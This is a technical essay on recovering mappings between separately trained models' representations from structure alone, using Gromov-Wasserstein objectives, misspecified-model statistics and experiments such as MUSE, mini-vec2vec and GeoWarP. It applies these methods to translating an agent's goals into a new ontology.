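With the entropy term mentioned earlier, a solver minimizes R(T) + ε K(T) instead of R(T) alone. The entropy penalty K is 0 when the plan spreads every state evenly over all partners, and it grows as the plan becomes sharper. The number ε (epsilon) sets its weight. With n equally weighted states on each side, the solution has the form

T(i, k) = (1/n²) exp((f(i) + g(k) − c(i, k)) / ε).

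Here c(i, k) is the cost of matching new state i with old state k, and the numbers f(i) and g(k) make the rows and columns add up correctly. Houry and colleagues state this formula for ordinary optimal transport, where the costs are fixed in advance. In the Gromov-Wasserstein problem, the cost of a match depends on where the plan sends the other states:

c(i, k) = 2 Σ (D′(i, j) − D(k, l))² T(j, l),

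where the sum runs over all j and l. Solvers therefore update the costs and the plan in turn until both settle.

The formula divides the costs by ε, so the sharpness of a plan depends on the ratio of the cost differences to ε, which the user chooses. Halving ε has the same direct effect on the exponent as doubling every cost difference. The next table shows this effect in the hospital example. It lists the partners of new state c, whose correct partner is C, in the solution closest to the winning mapping.

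| ε | Share of c sent to A | Share of c sent to B | Average normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.01 |

The distances are the same in every row, but a user might conclude that the match for c is doubtful at ε = 1 and almost certain at ε = 0.25. The share sent to C, the correct partner, is close to zero in every row, so the doubt revealed by softening the plan is only between two wrong partners.

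Removing the penalty doesn't make sharpness more informative. The objective here is concave, as in the case Vayer analyzed, so the unpenalized optimum would be perfectly sharp for any distances between three states, provided there are no ties.

The penalty also affects the score. Houry and colleagues note that when ε is above zero, a structure's minimum score against itself is no longer zero. They correct for this by subtracting terms computed by matching each structure to itself. Without such a correction, someone who reads a penalized score as a residual may see a misfit where there is none.

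### What steepness measures when the model is wrong

Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem. Maximum likelihood fits a model by choosing the parameter value θ (theta) that makes the observed data most probable. If the likelihood falls off steeply on both sides of its peak, even a slightly different θ fits the data much worse, and the estimate is precise. When the model is correct, the estimate approaches the true θ as data accumulate, and the steepness indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value.

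Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) examines the case where the model is wrong, meaning that no value of θ gives the true distribution of the data. Under suitable conditions, the estimate still converges to a definite value θ*, but this may not be the value the researcher wants to know. The limit θ* gives the distribution in the model that is closest to the true one, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much worse, on average, the model predicts the data than the true distribution would.

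Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, sets out the mathematics for a single parameter. Let J be the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at θ*, for one observation, and let V be the variance of its slope there. With n observations, the estimate is approximately normal, with

mean θ* and variance V / (nJ²).

If the model is correct, V equals J and the variance simplifies to the standard 1/(nJ). If the model is wrong, V and J generally differ, and the longer formula gives the correct spread. In both cases the formula describes the scatter of the estimate around θ*. A steeper peak means a larger J and usually less scatter, but the researcher cannot infer from J how far θ* is from the value they wanted.

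A model can have a unique, steep optimum and still be wrong. In *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) assume that θ* is the only minimum and that the curvature there is positive, whether or not the model is correct. They call θ* the pseudo-true value and reserve "true value" for a parameter that reproduces the actual distribution.

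Bayesian methods have the same limitation. They start with a prior distribution over θ and update it on the data to get a posterior. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that under a wrong model the posterior typically approaches a normal distribution that narrows around θ*. Its variance is 1/(nJ), which is generally not the variance of the estimate, so the posterior can misstate the uncertainty even about θ*. In their example, the model assumes a variance of 1 when the real variance is σ². If σ is 2, a 95% interval for the mean contains it only about 67% of the time. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), they showed that the posterior also concentrates near the closest available distributions when the model has infinitely many parameters.

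The choice between mappings can be put in the same terms. Suppose an agent assumes that the new distances equal the old ones under the correct mapping, apart from independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it considers all six mappings equally likely beforehand, the probability of each is proportional to

exp(−total / 0.02).

The runner-up then gets a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, and the intended mapping gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Measuring the same distances more precisely would make the intended mapping's probability even smaller. The agent's calculation is correct given its assumption that blood tests and symptoms differ only by measurement error, but that assumption is false because they differ by much more.

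Correcting the estimate of uncertainty wouldn't solve this. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), the statistician David Freedman argues that the variance formula above, known as the sandwich estimator, makes little difference if the model is nearly right. If the model is badly wrong, he argues, the formula may give a better variance for a parameter that is likely to be meaningless. Resampling the data to see how often the best-fitting mapping changes has the same weakness, since it measures only how stable the best fit is.

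Researchers can detect some wrong models from the data alone. White proposed a test that compares two quantities, J and V, which should be equal if the model is correct. Golden and colleagues extended it to a large family of tests. A significant difference is evidence that the model is wrong, but equality doesn't prove the model is right, because a model can predict the data perfectly while its parameter means something other than what the researcher thinks.

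For instance, suppose a thermometer reads half a degree too high on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one degree. Someone who assumes that the readings center on the true temperature will find that they follow the predicted bell curve exactly. The standard error is 0.1 degrees after 100 readings and 0.01 after 10,000, but the estimate is off by half a degree in both cases, and no test on these readings can reveal it. The hospital example resembles the thermometer more than White's general case, because its residual is zero and there is no misfit to detect. The user could at least have learned from a large residual at the best mapping that the two models measure different things.

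### When the diagnostics do identify the intended mapping

The diagnostics are informative if the intended mapping minimizes the objective or comes close enough to the minimum. How close is enough depends on the gap. Write m for the lowest residual and δ (delta) for the gap to the next lowest. Every mapping other than the winner then has a residual of at least m + δ. So if

R(φ*) < m + δ,

the intended mapping φ* must be the winner. A wide gap is useful because it allows the intended mapping to fit less well and still satisfy the condition. In the hospital example, using the totals from the table, m is 0 and δ is 0.5, while the intended mapping scores 2.

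R(φ*) is unknown in practice, but one way to bound it is to bound how far the two metrics can disagree. Suppose we know that, under the intended mapping, every new distance is within e of the old one. In the hospital example, the closest alternative is the mapping that mixes up the distances 2 and 2.5. Its total exceeds that of the intended mapping by at least 0.5 − 2e, and the other alternatives are easier to rule out. The intended mapping therefore has the lowest total whenever e is below 0.25. This threshold depends only on the old distances, so a user could calculate it before learning the new model. The actual disagreement between symptoms and blood tests is 1 for both AB and BC, four times the limit.

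Carlone uses the term "estimation contracts" for conditions of this kind, which guarantee that an algorithm returns an estimate close to the truth if its input meets them. The conditions depend on the share of outliers, which are measurements that may be arbitrarily wrong. If outliers are a small minority and the remaining measurements are informative enough, the estimate must be close to the truth. But a majority of outliers can agree on any answer, so no method that returns a single best fit is safe. For such cases, Carlone recommends algorithms that return a short list of estimates, at least one of which is probably close to the truth.

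A short list can help with mappings too, but its length has to match what the user knows. If the hospital knows only that the intended mapping's total is no higher than 2, three candidates remain. The reversed mapping and the runner-up both give good health a utility of −10, while the intended mapping gives it 10. A list of the two best mappings would have left out the intended one, and both mappings on it would have made good health the worst state.

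Whether two real ontologies satisfy the condition has to be tested, and experiments with known mappings have found pairs that do and pairs that don't. How the agent learned its metrics can provide some evidence. If both metrics count the steps that the same actions take in the same environment, a small e is plausible. If one reflects symptoms and the other blood chemistry, there is little reason to expect a small e, and the hospital would need patients with both kinds of record to measure it.

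## Experiments in which structure alone finds the right mapping

In the hospital example, states that are close together by symptoms can be far apart by blood tests. Many pairs of models have much more similar structures, and researchers have repeatedly recovered the right mapping between them from structure alone. The researchers know the true pairs but use them only to score the finished mapping.

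### Word translation

Much of the early work was on translating words. A word embedding gives each word a vector, often a list of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that embeddings of different languages have similar shapes, and they used 5,000 known translations to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to another's.

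In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) mapped English word vectors onto Italian ones without known translations. Their system, MUSE, first trains a discriminator to distinguish mapped English vectors from real Italian ones, while a second program adjusts the map W to make that harder. W stays close to orthogonal, so it acts much like a rotation or reflection and roughly preserves the distances between vectors. MUSE then takes frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbors under W, treats them as translations, and computes the orthogonal map that brings these pairs closest together. This problem, called orthogonal Procrustes, has an exact solution. If the columns of X and Y hold the paired vectors, and UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ, the best map is W = UVᵀ.

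On an English-Italian benchmark, MUSE translated 66.2% of the test words correctly, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used known pairs. Conneau and colleagues chose between versions of the map without a dictionary by using the average similarity between the 10,000 most frequent words and their proposed translations. They found that this average closely followed the real accuracy. In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola applied the Gromov-Wasserstein objective itself to word embeddings.

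These methods assume that embeddings of different languages have nearly the same structure. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested this by building nearest-neighbor graphs of frequent English nouns and of their Spanish translations. The two graphs had the same structure in only one of ten random samples. They then ran MUSE from English into seven languages and, for comparison, fitted a map using words spelled the same in both languages as known pairs.

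| Target language | Correct without known pairs | Correct with identically spelled words | Difference between neighbor graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| Greek | 0.07% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| Finnish | 0.09% | 28.0% | 7.33 |
| Estonian | 0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |

The last column compares the eigenvalues of the two languages' neighbor graphs, which summarize the graphs' shape. MUSE performed worse when the graphs were less similar. More data didn't help, since a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words also gave 0%. But for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, about one run in ten did roughly as well as the Turkish runs, so most runs missed a mapping that the method could find.

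Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed the difference between languages by using MUSE to match English words to themselves. They trained embeddings on two separate samples of English Wikipedia, using five algorithms. When both embeddings came from the same algorithm, over 99% of the test words matched correctly. When the algorithms differed, no test words matched correctly in any of the ten combinations. A linear map fitted to 5,000 known pairs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so a good map existed in every case.

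Hartmann and colleagues concluded, by elimination, that the search gets stuck in local optima. If so, these cases are search failures, but they didn't compare MUSE's scores for the good and bad maps, so an objective mismatch remains possible. Two years later, in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) still found that such methods scored 0% on many distant pairs, such as English and Japanese. They also blamed the search, saying it started too far from a good map for later refinement to succeed.

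### Text encoders

A text encoder turns a whole sentence or passage into a vector. Matching two encoders poses a new difficulty, because the two sides may not have a single text in common. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, solves this by matching groups of texts first. The method sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and computes the similarity between every two cluster centers. With S and S′ for the two tables of similarities, it looks for the one-to-one matching π that maximizes

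Σ S(i, j) · S′(π(i), π(j)).

For one-to-one matchings, this is equivalent to minimizing the squared differences between the two tables, which is the Gromov-Wasserstein problem with similarities in place of distances. A single matching of clusters is often wrong, so Dar repeats the procedure 30 times on fresh clusterings and combines the results. Dar uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair individual texts and fits a first rotation to these provisional pairs, then refines it by repeatedly matching texts to their nearest neighbors and refitting.

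Dar tested all 20 ordered pairs of five encoders. Between 96% and 100% of the 8,192 test texts had their true partner as nearest neighbor, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The first rotation varied in quality from run to run, but after refinement the runs ended with nearly identical average similarities. In this case, the runs agreed and the mapping was correct. Runs rarely failed, and only for one pair of encoders, for which Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. Even the failed runs matched about 90% of the texts correctly.

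### Images and text

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to models of different kinds of data. Their method, GeoWarP, has two steps.

The first is cluster matching, in which GeoWarP draws up to 10,000 vectors from each model, sorts each sample into 30 clusters, and finds the matching that makes the geometry of the two sets of cluster centers most similar. It does this 30 times, averages the results, and uses the average to give individual items provisional partners. Thirty clusters allow more than 10³² matchings, but on a similar benchmark the solver found the certified optimum for problems of up to 40 classes, so search failure is a much smaller concern at this size than it was for MUSE.

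The second step improves the assignment of partners and the rotation in turn. The objective is

minimize over W and T: Σ T(i, j) · ‖W xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are vectors from the two models, T is a transport plan, and W is a rotation that carries the first model's vectors into the second model's space. With W fixed, GeoWarP can compute the best one-to-one assignment exactly. With the assignment fixed, orthogonal Procrustes gives the best W. GeoWarP alternates between the two 100 times, each time on a new random batch. The joint problem is non-convex, so the result depends on the starting point that cluster matching provides.

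Schnaus and colleagues score the mappings by FOSCTTM, the fraction of candidates that lie closer to the mapped item than its true match does. Perfect matching gives 0 and chance gives 0.5. The score was 0.0000 on nine of ten pairs of text encoders and 0.0002 on the tenth. On one of these pairs, cluster matching without any refinement reached 0.000, so the structure was sufficient for a perfect match. A Gromov-Wasserstein solver that started from a random plan still scored 0.455 on that pair, which is close to chance.

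They then combined seven vision models with three language models. GeoWarP received images and captions from the MS COCO dataset, but never an image together with its own caption. Its average score over the 21 pairs was 0.154, so with about 40,500 test images, some 6,200 wrong candidates ranked above the right one. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, while CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006. GeoWarP's mappings thus mostly matched the kind of scene and object, but not the individual image. When the captions came from a different dataset than the images, so that the fitting data contained no true pairs, its average was 0.236.

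In value translation, a mapping that gets only the broad category of a state right would preserve a goal that assigns the same utility to every state in a category, but it would be of little use for a goal about one particular object in a scene.

### Why success tracks shared geometry

GeoWarP also worked on some scientific data, scoring 0.033 on brain scans from different people and 0.089 on two kinds of measurement of the same blood cells. It failed on other data, such as tissue images and CT scans. To explain the difference, Schnaus and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the geometry of each pair was.

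CKA takes two sets of vectors for the same items, listed in the same order. After subtracting the average vector from each set, one computes the inner product of every two vectors within a set. Let K(i, j) be the inner product for items i and j in the first model, and L(i, j) the inner product for the same two items in the second. Then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²).

CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if their geometries are unrelated. Schnaus and colleagues use a version corrected for sampling bias. Across 14 pairs of data types, the rank correlation between CKA and FOSCTTM was −0.82, so pairs with more similar geometry tended to have smaller errors.

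Such a correlation makes sense, because CKA measures how well the intended mapping fits. If K and L are scaled so that their squared entries each add up to 1, then

Σ (K(i, j) − L(i, j))² = 2 − 2 · CKA.

The left side is a residual under the true pairing, computed with inner products instead of distances. A high CKA means the intended mapping has a low residual, which makes it harder for a wrong mapping to have a lower one.

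But a mapping's CKA doesn't measure how well rival mappings fit. We can calculate CKA for the hospital example by drawing each model's three states as the corners of a triangle. The intended mapping has a CKA of about 0.74, higher than the 0.66 that Schnaus and colleagues report for text encoders, where GeoWarP was almost perfect. However, the reversed mapping has a CKA of 1. Three states provide far less structure than thousands of texts, so a wrong mapping can more easily fit them by chance.

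Two of the biological datasets show that a high CKA does not guarantee a correct mapping with real data either. Measurements of gene activity and surface proteins in single cells had the highest CKA of all, 0.96, but the error averaged 0.22 and varied widely between runs. A dataset of gene activity and DNA accessibility had a CKA of 0.86 and a more stable error of about 0.21. In the typical run that Schnaus and colleagues plot, GeoWarP separated the four cell lines cleanly but swapped two of them. Disagreement between runs might have alerted a user to a problem in the first dataset, but probably not in the second.

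For galaxy images and spectra, the error was 0.57 and barely varied across five runs. Unrelated wrong mappings should average about 0.5, so this consistency may point to a systematic error rather than a search that ended at unrelated mappings. The CKA was only 0.18, which would have been a useful warning.

A user who needs the mapping can't get this warning, because computing CKA requires the true pairs, so that K(i, j) and L(i, j) refer to the same two items. The measure in the last column of the word-translation table has the same drawback, because Søgaard and colleagues computed it from words and their dictionary translations. Computing CKA under the fitted mapping would be circular, since GeoWarP chooses its cluster matching to maximize that number. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two models are similar enough to align.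 A small set of known pairs would allow a rough estimate, and it also improves GeoWarP's mappings considerably.

### When recovery is guaranteed

Han, Rigollet and Stepaniants (2023), in *Covariance alignment*, work out how much data the Gromov-Wasserstein approach needs when the two structures are known to agree. Two medical studies measure the same d compounds in the blood of m and n patients, but the compounds have no names and the second study lists them in a different order. Han and colleagues assume that the measurements follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, apart from the order, so any two compounds rise and fall together to the same extent in both studies. The method estimates a covariance matrix from each study and looks for the reordering that makes the two matrices agree best.

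If no direction in the data has a variance above 1, the expected error is at most ε provided that

min(m, n) ≥ C · d log d / ε² and mn ≥ C · d³ log d / ε⁴,

where C is a constant. In general, no method can manage with less data, except by a constant factor. For two studies of equal size, the number of patients needed grows roughly as d to the power 1.5. Estimating Σ itself to the same accuracy takes a number that grows as d², so the compounds can be matched before anyone knows their covariances precisely.

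Han and colleagues measure the error by how much the reordered covariance matrices differ, not by how many compounds are matched wrongly. If two compounds have the same covariances with everything else, exchanging them does not change the error, even if one is a nutrient and the other a poison. If Σ is the identity matrix, every order fits equally well and no amount of data can identify the right one. The uniqueness diagnostics should detect ties like these. The theorem does not cover objective mismatch, because with a shared Σ the intended mapping fits perfectly once there is enough data.

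### How far do models converge?

Researchers dispute whether separately trained models share enough structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on one representation as the models and their training data grow, because they all model the same reality. If they are right, the intended mapping between two ontologies should fit better as both improve. Value translation is a less favorable case, though, because the agent has usually given up the old ontology because it was inadequate.

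In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" revision. Schnaus and colleagues report that Gröger's team found that, after accounting for network size, larger models mainly come to agree about which items are near neighbors, and much less about distances across the whole space. Junwon You and colleagues found convergence in both local and global relations, but weaker agreement on the distances themselves. These results matter for the Gromov-Wasserstein objective because it compares all distances and gives large ones a lot of influence. Schnaus and colleagues themselves found that images and text agree more on coarse clusters than on close neighbors. This is compatible with the finding by Gröger's team, which looked mainly at how agreement changes with scale, while Schnaus and colleagues looked mainly at how much agreement there is.

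Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that systems have similar representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, including their senses, goals, training data and resources. Biologists use "Umwelt" to mean the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red. Bosch and colleagues reject the idea of a single best representation and argue that the remaining differences between systems are systematic rather than noise. For instance, most conventionally trained vision networks recognize objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

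If an agent acquires new sensors or a new training objective, its new ontology should eventually agree with other good ones on the Platonic view. On the Umwelt view, the ontologies may continue to differ in which things count as similar, however much data the agent collects, and the intended mapping may never fit well. Bosch and colleagues cite evidence of differences between species, people and networks that makes it risky to assume convergence. The results on text encoders fit either view, because these encoders learn from similar text for similar purposes.

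*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models of text, images, sound and brain activity share a geometry but doubts that it is a fundamental feature of reality. The common structure could come from the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, or the conditions of human life on Earth. Structure with such a local origin may be good enough for translating a goal, as long as both of the agent's ontologies share that origin.

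### What the color labels add

In the color study by Kawakita and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings led to the correct match for most colors. The researchers claim only that the two similarity structures correspond, and say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colors internally as people do. The result therefore doesn't show that color words mean the same to GPT-4 as they do to people.

Even the claim that the matches are correct depends on the color labels, which exist because people and GPT-4 responded to the same 93 colors. People rated pairs of colors, while GPT-4 received each color's hex code, a six-character code for its red, green and blue components. A match counts as correct if the same color produced both responses. This is the kind of causal link that Russell's theory relied on, and it comes from the experimental procedure rather than from the ratings.

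Suppose the best match had paired people's red with GPT-4's blue, and so on through the list, with the same low residual. GPT-4 might rate the code for blue as people rate red, in which case the labels are right and the structural match is wrong. But if someone had mixed up the codes when saving the ratings, the match would be right and the labels wrong. The two tables of ratings would be identical either way, so only a record of how the data were collected could show which had happened.

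The labels also remain valid where the structures differ. Kawakita and colleagues compared 426 people with typical color vision to 257 with red-green color blindness. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.57, but the best structural match paired only 7.5% of the colors correctly. People from the two groups could still establish which color was which by pointing to the same patch.

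## Experiments in which the objective prefers a wrong mapping

When a match between two models fails, the solver may have missed the best-scoring mapping, or that mapping may itself be wrong. In a small problem, trying every mapping shows which happened. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did this for ten kinds of object, including cats and airplanes. For each kind, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and, separately, a language model's vectors for several descriptions. They then used the Gromov-Wasserstein objective to score all 3,628,800 ways of pairing the image averages with the text averages, so they could not have missed the best-scoring mapping.

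Most vision models matched more than the 10% of object kinds that guessing would get right, but the mapping with the lowest residual was often partly wrong. With one language model, the most successful vision model, from the DINOv2 family, matched an average of 80% of the ten kinds correctly on a standard set of photographs. With a different language model, a DINOv2 model matched all of the same ten kinds correctly, so the choice of language model can determine whether the intended mapping has the lowest residual.

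In another test, Schnaus and colleagues started from the correct mapping and shuffled a growing share of the partners. The fit got steadily worse on average, but this doesn't show that the correct mapping fits best, because each average covers 100 random shuffles and a few wrong mappings that fit better would hardly change it. In the hospital example, the five wrong mappings have an average total of 2.4, which is worse than the intended mapping's 2, yet two of the five fit better than the intended mapping.

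### Failed matches between image and text models

Nobody can try every mapping between thousands of photographs and captions, so Yin and colleagues looked for other ways to separate the two causes of failure. They repeated the earlier test of GeoWarP on MS COCO, again with no photograph's own caption among the texts. They combined seven vision configurations, two of which read out the same vision model in different ways, with three text encoders. Five random seeds for each of the 21 combinations gave 105 fits.

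A fit counted as failed if its FOSCTTM error on the test photographs was above 0.05. At an error of 0.05, about 2,000 wrong captions rank above the right one for the average photograph.

By this standard, 68 of the 105 fits failed. Yin and colleagues also tried running four shorter fits for each combination and seed and keeping the one with the best score, but 65 still failed. These restarts helped some combinations considerably. They cut the average error from 0.043 to 0.013 for a DINOv2 model and the text encoder MPNet, but only from 0.447 to 0.430 for iBOT-B, another vision model, and MPNet. Seven other methods that use no known pairs, including MUSE and a Gromov-Wasserstein solver, each failed in at least 102 cases. A good map existed in every case, since a rotation fitted to true pairs succeeded in all 105, with an average error of 0.0036.

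Yin and colleagues illustrate one of the failed maps, from iBOT-B to MPNet, with four photographs that they selected without looking at the results. For a photograph of double-decker buses, the three captions closest to the mapped vector all described zebras or other animals on grassland. For a photograph of a studio apartment, the three closest captions described plates of food. In both cases, the captions resembled each other but were unrelated to the photograph. An agent that used such a map to translate its goal would give a state with buses the utility of a state with zebras.

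### Scoring a better map on the same objective

Yin and colleagues obtained better maps for comparison without using any image-caption pairs. They knew which vectors belonged to the same photograph because all the vision models had processed the same photographs. They joined each photograph's vectors from the seven configurations into one vector, compressed it to 768 numbers, and did the same for the texts. They then ran GeoWarP's fitting procedure once, between the two combined spaces, and used the known correspondences within each medium to convert the result into a map for every pair of models. None of these pooled maps failed, and their average error was 0.0099.

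GeoWarP's refinement step maximizes the score

S(W, π) = (1/b) Σ (W xᵢ) · y_π(i),

where the sum runs over a batch of b images, W is the map and π assigns each image vector xᵢ a text vector. For vectors of length 1, this is equivalent to minimizing the squared distances in GeoWarP's objective.

Yin and colleagues used the same batches of unpaired images and texts to compute S for the pooled map and for the map GeoWarP had found for the single pair. They had stored the single-pair maps for 103 of the 105 fits.

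| Result of the single-pair fit | Fits | Error, single-pair map | Error, pooled map | Score, single-pair map | Score, pooled map | Fits where the pooled map scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (error up to 0.05) | 38 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.566 | 0.564 | 13 |
| Moderate failure (0.05 to 0.3) | 48 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.538 | 0.547 | 44 |
| Near chance (above 0.3) | 17 | 0.405 | 0.017 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 2 |

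In 44 of the 48 moderate failures, the pooled map had a smaller error and a higher score than the single-pair map, so these are search failures. When Yin and colleagues ran five more solver steps from the pooled map, the resulting map scored higher than the single-pair map in all 48 cases. Five more steps from the single-pair map changed its score by less than 0.0006, so the solver had settled in a local optimum.

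In 15 of the 17 near-chance failures, the nearly useless map scored higher than the good one, which makes these cases objective mismatches.

All 15 cases involve iBOT-B, with each of its five seeds paired with each of the three text encoders, so they are not fully independent. iBOT-B's geometry also agreed least with that of the text encoders, with an average CKA of 0.489, compared with at least 0.60 for the other six configurations. The result therefore shows that a mismatch can happen with ordinary models, but it gives little evidence of how many models are affected.

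Some of the 15 cases also involve a failed search. In three of them, taking five solver steps from the pooled map produced a map that scored higher than the near-chance map. Over these steps, the average error of all 17 pooled maps rose from 0.017 to 0.035, which is still below the failure threshold, so in those three cases a good map with a better score probably existed near the pooled one. The other 12 might also have outscored the near-chance map with more steps. The near-chance map therefore outscored the pooled map itself in 15 cases, but this does not prove that the best-scoring map overall was wrong in each.

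Score and accuracy also disagreed, though less severely, when GeoWarP succeeded. In 25 of the 38 successful fits, its own map scored higher than the pooled map, although the pooled maps had about a quarter of the error on average. Running extra solver steps from the pooled maps also increased the average error in all three groups. Among the highest-scoring maps, a higher score can therefore mean a slightly worse map.

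### Starting the solver at the right map

An experiment with molecules gives the clearest evidence of a mismatch. Yin and colleagues tested all 20 combinations of five chemical structure encoders and four text encoders. The chemical encoders read molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of characters, and were trained on molecules alone, without any text. The team did the unpaired fitting with 50,000 molecules and the descriptions of 50,000 others.

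The test had four steps:

1. They fitted a rotation to 26,407 molecules with their true descriptions. On 3,300 test pairs its average error was 0.056, so the two kinds of model share enough structure for a good match.
2. They ran GeoWarP without pairs. Its maps had an average error of 0.510, no better than chance.
3. They scored both kinds of map on unpaired data. The true-pair maps averaged 0.271 and the useless ones 0.522.
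4. They started the solver at the true-pair map and let it take five steps, each of which updates the matches and then the rotation.

The average score rose from 0.271 to 0.471, and the error rose from 0.056 to 0.188. Both rose on all 20 combinations. After five steps, the solver had covered about 80% of the score difference between the true-pair map and the useless one.

The solver started at the correct map, so a bad starting point can't explain the wrong result. If the correct map were a good local optimum, the solver would have stayed close to it, but it improved the score by moving away. Yin and colleagues had expected the error to exceed 0.30 within five steps. The drift was smaller than that, and the resulting maps were still much better than chance. The experiment doesn't show where the solver would have stopped.

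Combining the models had worked very well for photographs, but it did not solve the problem here. In the combined spaces, a map fitted to true pairs had an error of only 0.020, but five solver steps raised the error to 0.107 while the score rose from 0.254 to 0.414. The better geometry made a more accurate map possible, but the objective still gave a less accurate map a higher score.

Yin and colleagues also compared true-pair maps with unpaired ones on other kinds of data. The scores in the next table can be compared only within a row, because they depend on the models and the data. The row for photographs uses the combined spaces, and the other rows use single pairs of models.

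| Data | Error, true-pair map | Score, true-pair map | Error, unpaired map | Score, unpaired map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and captions | 0.001 | 0.606 | 0.003 | 0.605 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.0015 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.304 |
| Radiology images and reports | 0.146 | 0.361 | 0.466 | 0.456 |
| Molecules and descriptions | 0.056 | 0.271 | 0.510 | 0.522 |

For photographs, the two maps score almost equally on the objective, and both are very accurate. Five steps from the true-pair map raised its error only from 0.001 to 0.003. For English and Chinese sentences from TED talks, the true-pair map scores better on average. But the single-pair fits failed on 15 of 25 combinations, and the other ten had errors of at most 0.003. The pooled fit succeeded on all 25, which suggests that poor search caused most of these failures.

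In a preliminary test on the sentences, five steps from the true-pair map for one English and one Chinese encoder raised the score from 0.326 to 0.421, about half the increase seen with molecules. The error rose only from 0.0014 to 0.0019. A solver can usually improve the score a little by adapting to the particular items in a batch, so a rising score is a warning sign only when the map also moves away from the known pairs.

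As with the molecules, the unpaired maps for the radiology data are near chance but score higher than the true-pair maps. The evidence is weaker here because even the true-pair maps had an error of 0.146. A rotation may be too limited to relate these images to their reports.

It isn't clear what distinguishes the cases where the objective works, but one requirement seems to be that both sides cover the same content. Yin and colleagues removed all captions of animal photographs from the COCO texts, about 22% of the total, but kept the photographs. The average error of the pooled maps rose from 0.006–0.012 to 0.044–0.060. When they also removed vehicles and food, every fit failed.

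This is partly because a one-to-one assignment has to give each animal photograph in a batch a caption, even if no suitable one is left. An agent that replaces its ontology has a similar problem if the new ontology includes things that the old one had no states for. Yin and colleagues didn't compare scores in this experiment, so the failures could be due to the objective, the search or both.

### Agreement with other models as an alarm

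The test with true pairs identifies a mismatch only for someone who already has many pairs. Yin and colleagues also proposed an alarm that needs none. To check a map between a vision model v and a text encoder l, they take the 12 combinations that use neither v nor l and fit a map for each. They average the 12 maps' scores for every image and text in a batch, and find the one-to-one assignment π_ref with the highest total. The agreement of the map under test, whose own assignment is π, is

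a = (number of images i with π(i) = π_ref(i)) / b.

In a test on 161 maps for COCO, of which 124 had failed, agreement separated failed maps from good ones with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.873 for the score S. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed map gets a worse reading than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance.

Agreement was mainly better for comparing maps between different models. In six groups, repeated fits of the same two models with the same seed produced both good and failed maps. Within these groups, S ranked every good map above every failed one, while agreement had an AUROC of 0.944. Six groups is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier ones. Choosing the run with the best score is reasonable when at least one run has found a good map and the objective favors it.

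The alarm became much less accurate when Yin and colleagues excluded relatives of the models under test. For a DINOv2 model, for example, they also excluded the larger or smaller DINOv2 model. This left 5 to 12 reference maps, and the AUROC fell to 0.798, below that of the score. They had predicted at least 0.90. When they instead removed the same number of references at random, the AUROC averaged 0.903 and never fell below 0.829, so the smaller number of references doesn't fully explain the drop. Relatives may have helped because they share details of geometry with the model under test or because their maps happened to be more accurate than the rest, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

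This limits the alarm's use in value translation, where an agent with one old ontology and one new one has no other combinations to compare. It could create some by training each model several times, but the new copies would be closely related, so their agreement would be little evidence that an unrelated model would support the same mapping.

A fixed cutoff didn't transfer well either. On COCO, the best cutoff was an agreement of 0.0207, which caught 108 of the 124 failures with one false alarm. The same cutoff made no mistakes on the English and Chinese sentences. But on a combination of three smaller image-caption datasets, it flagged 13 of 20 successful pooled maps and missed the only failure. It also flagged 12 of the 21 maps fitted to true pairs, all of which were good.

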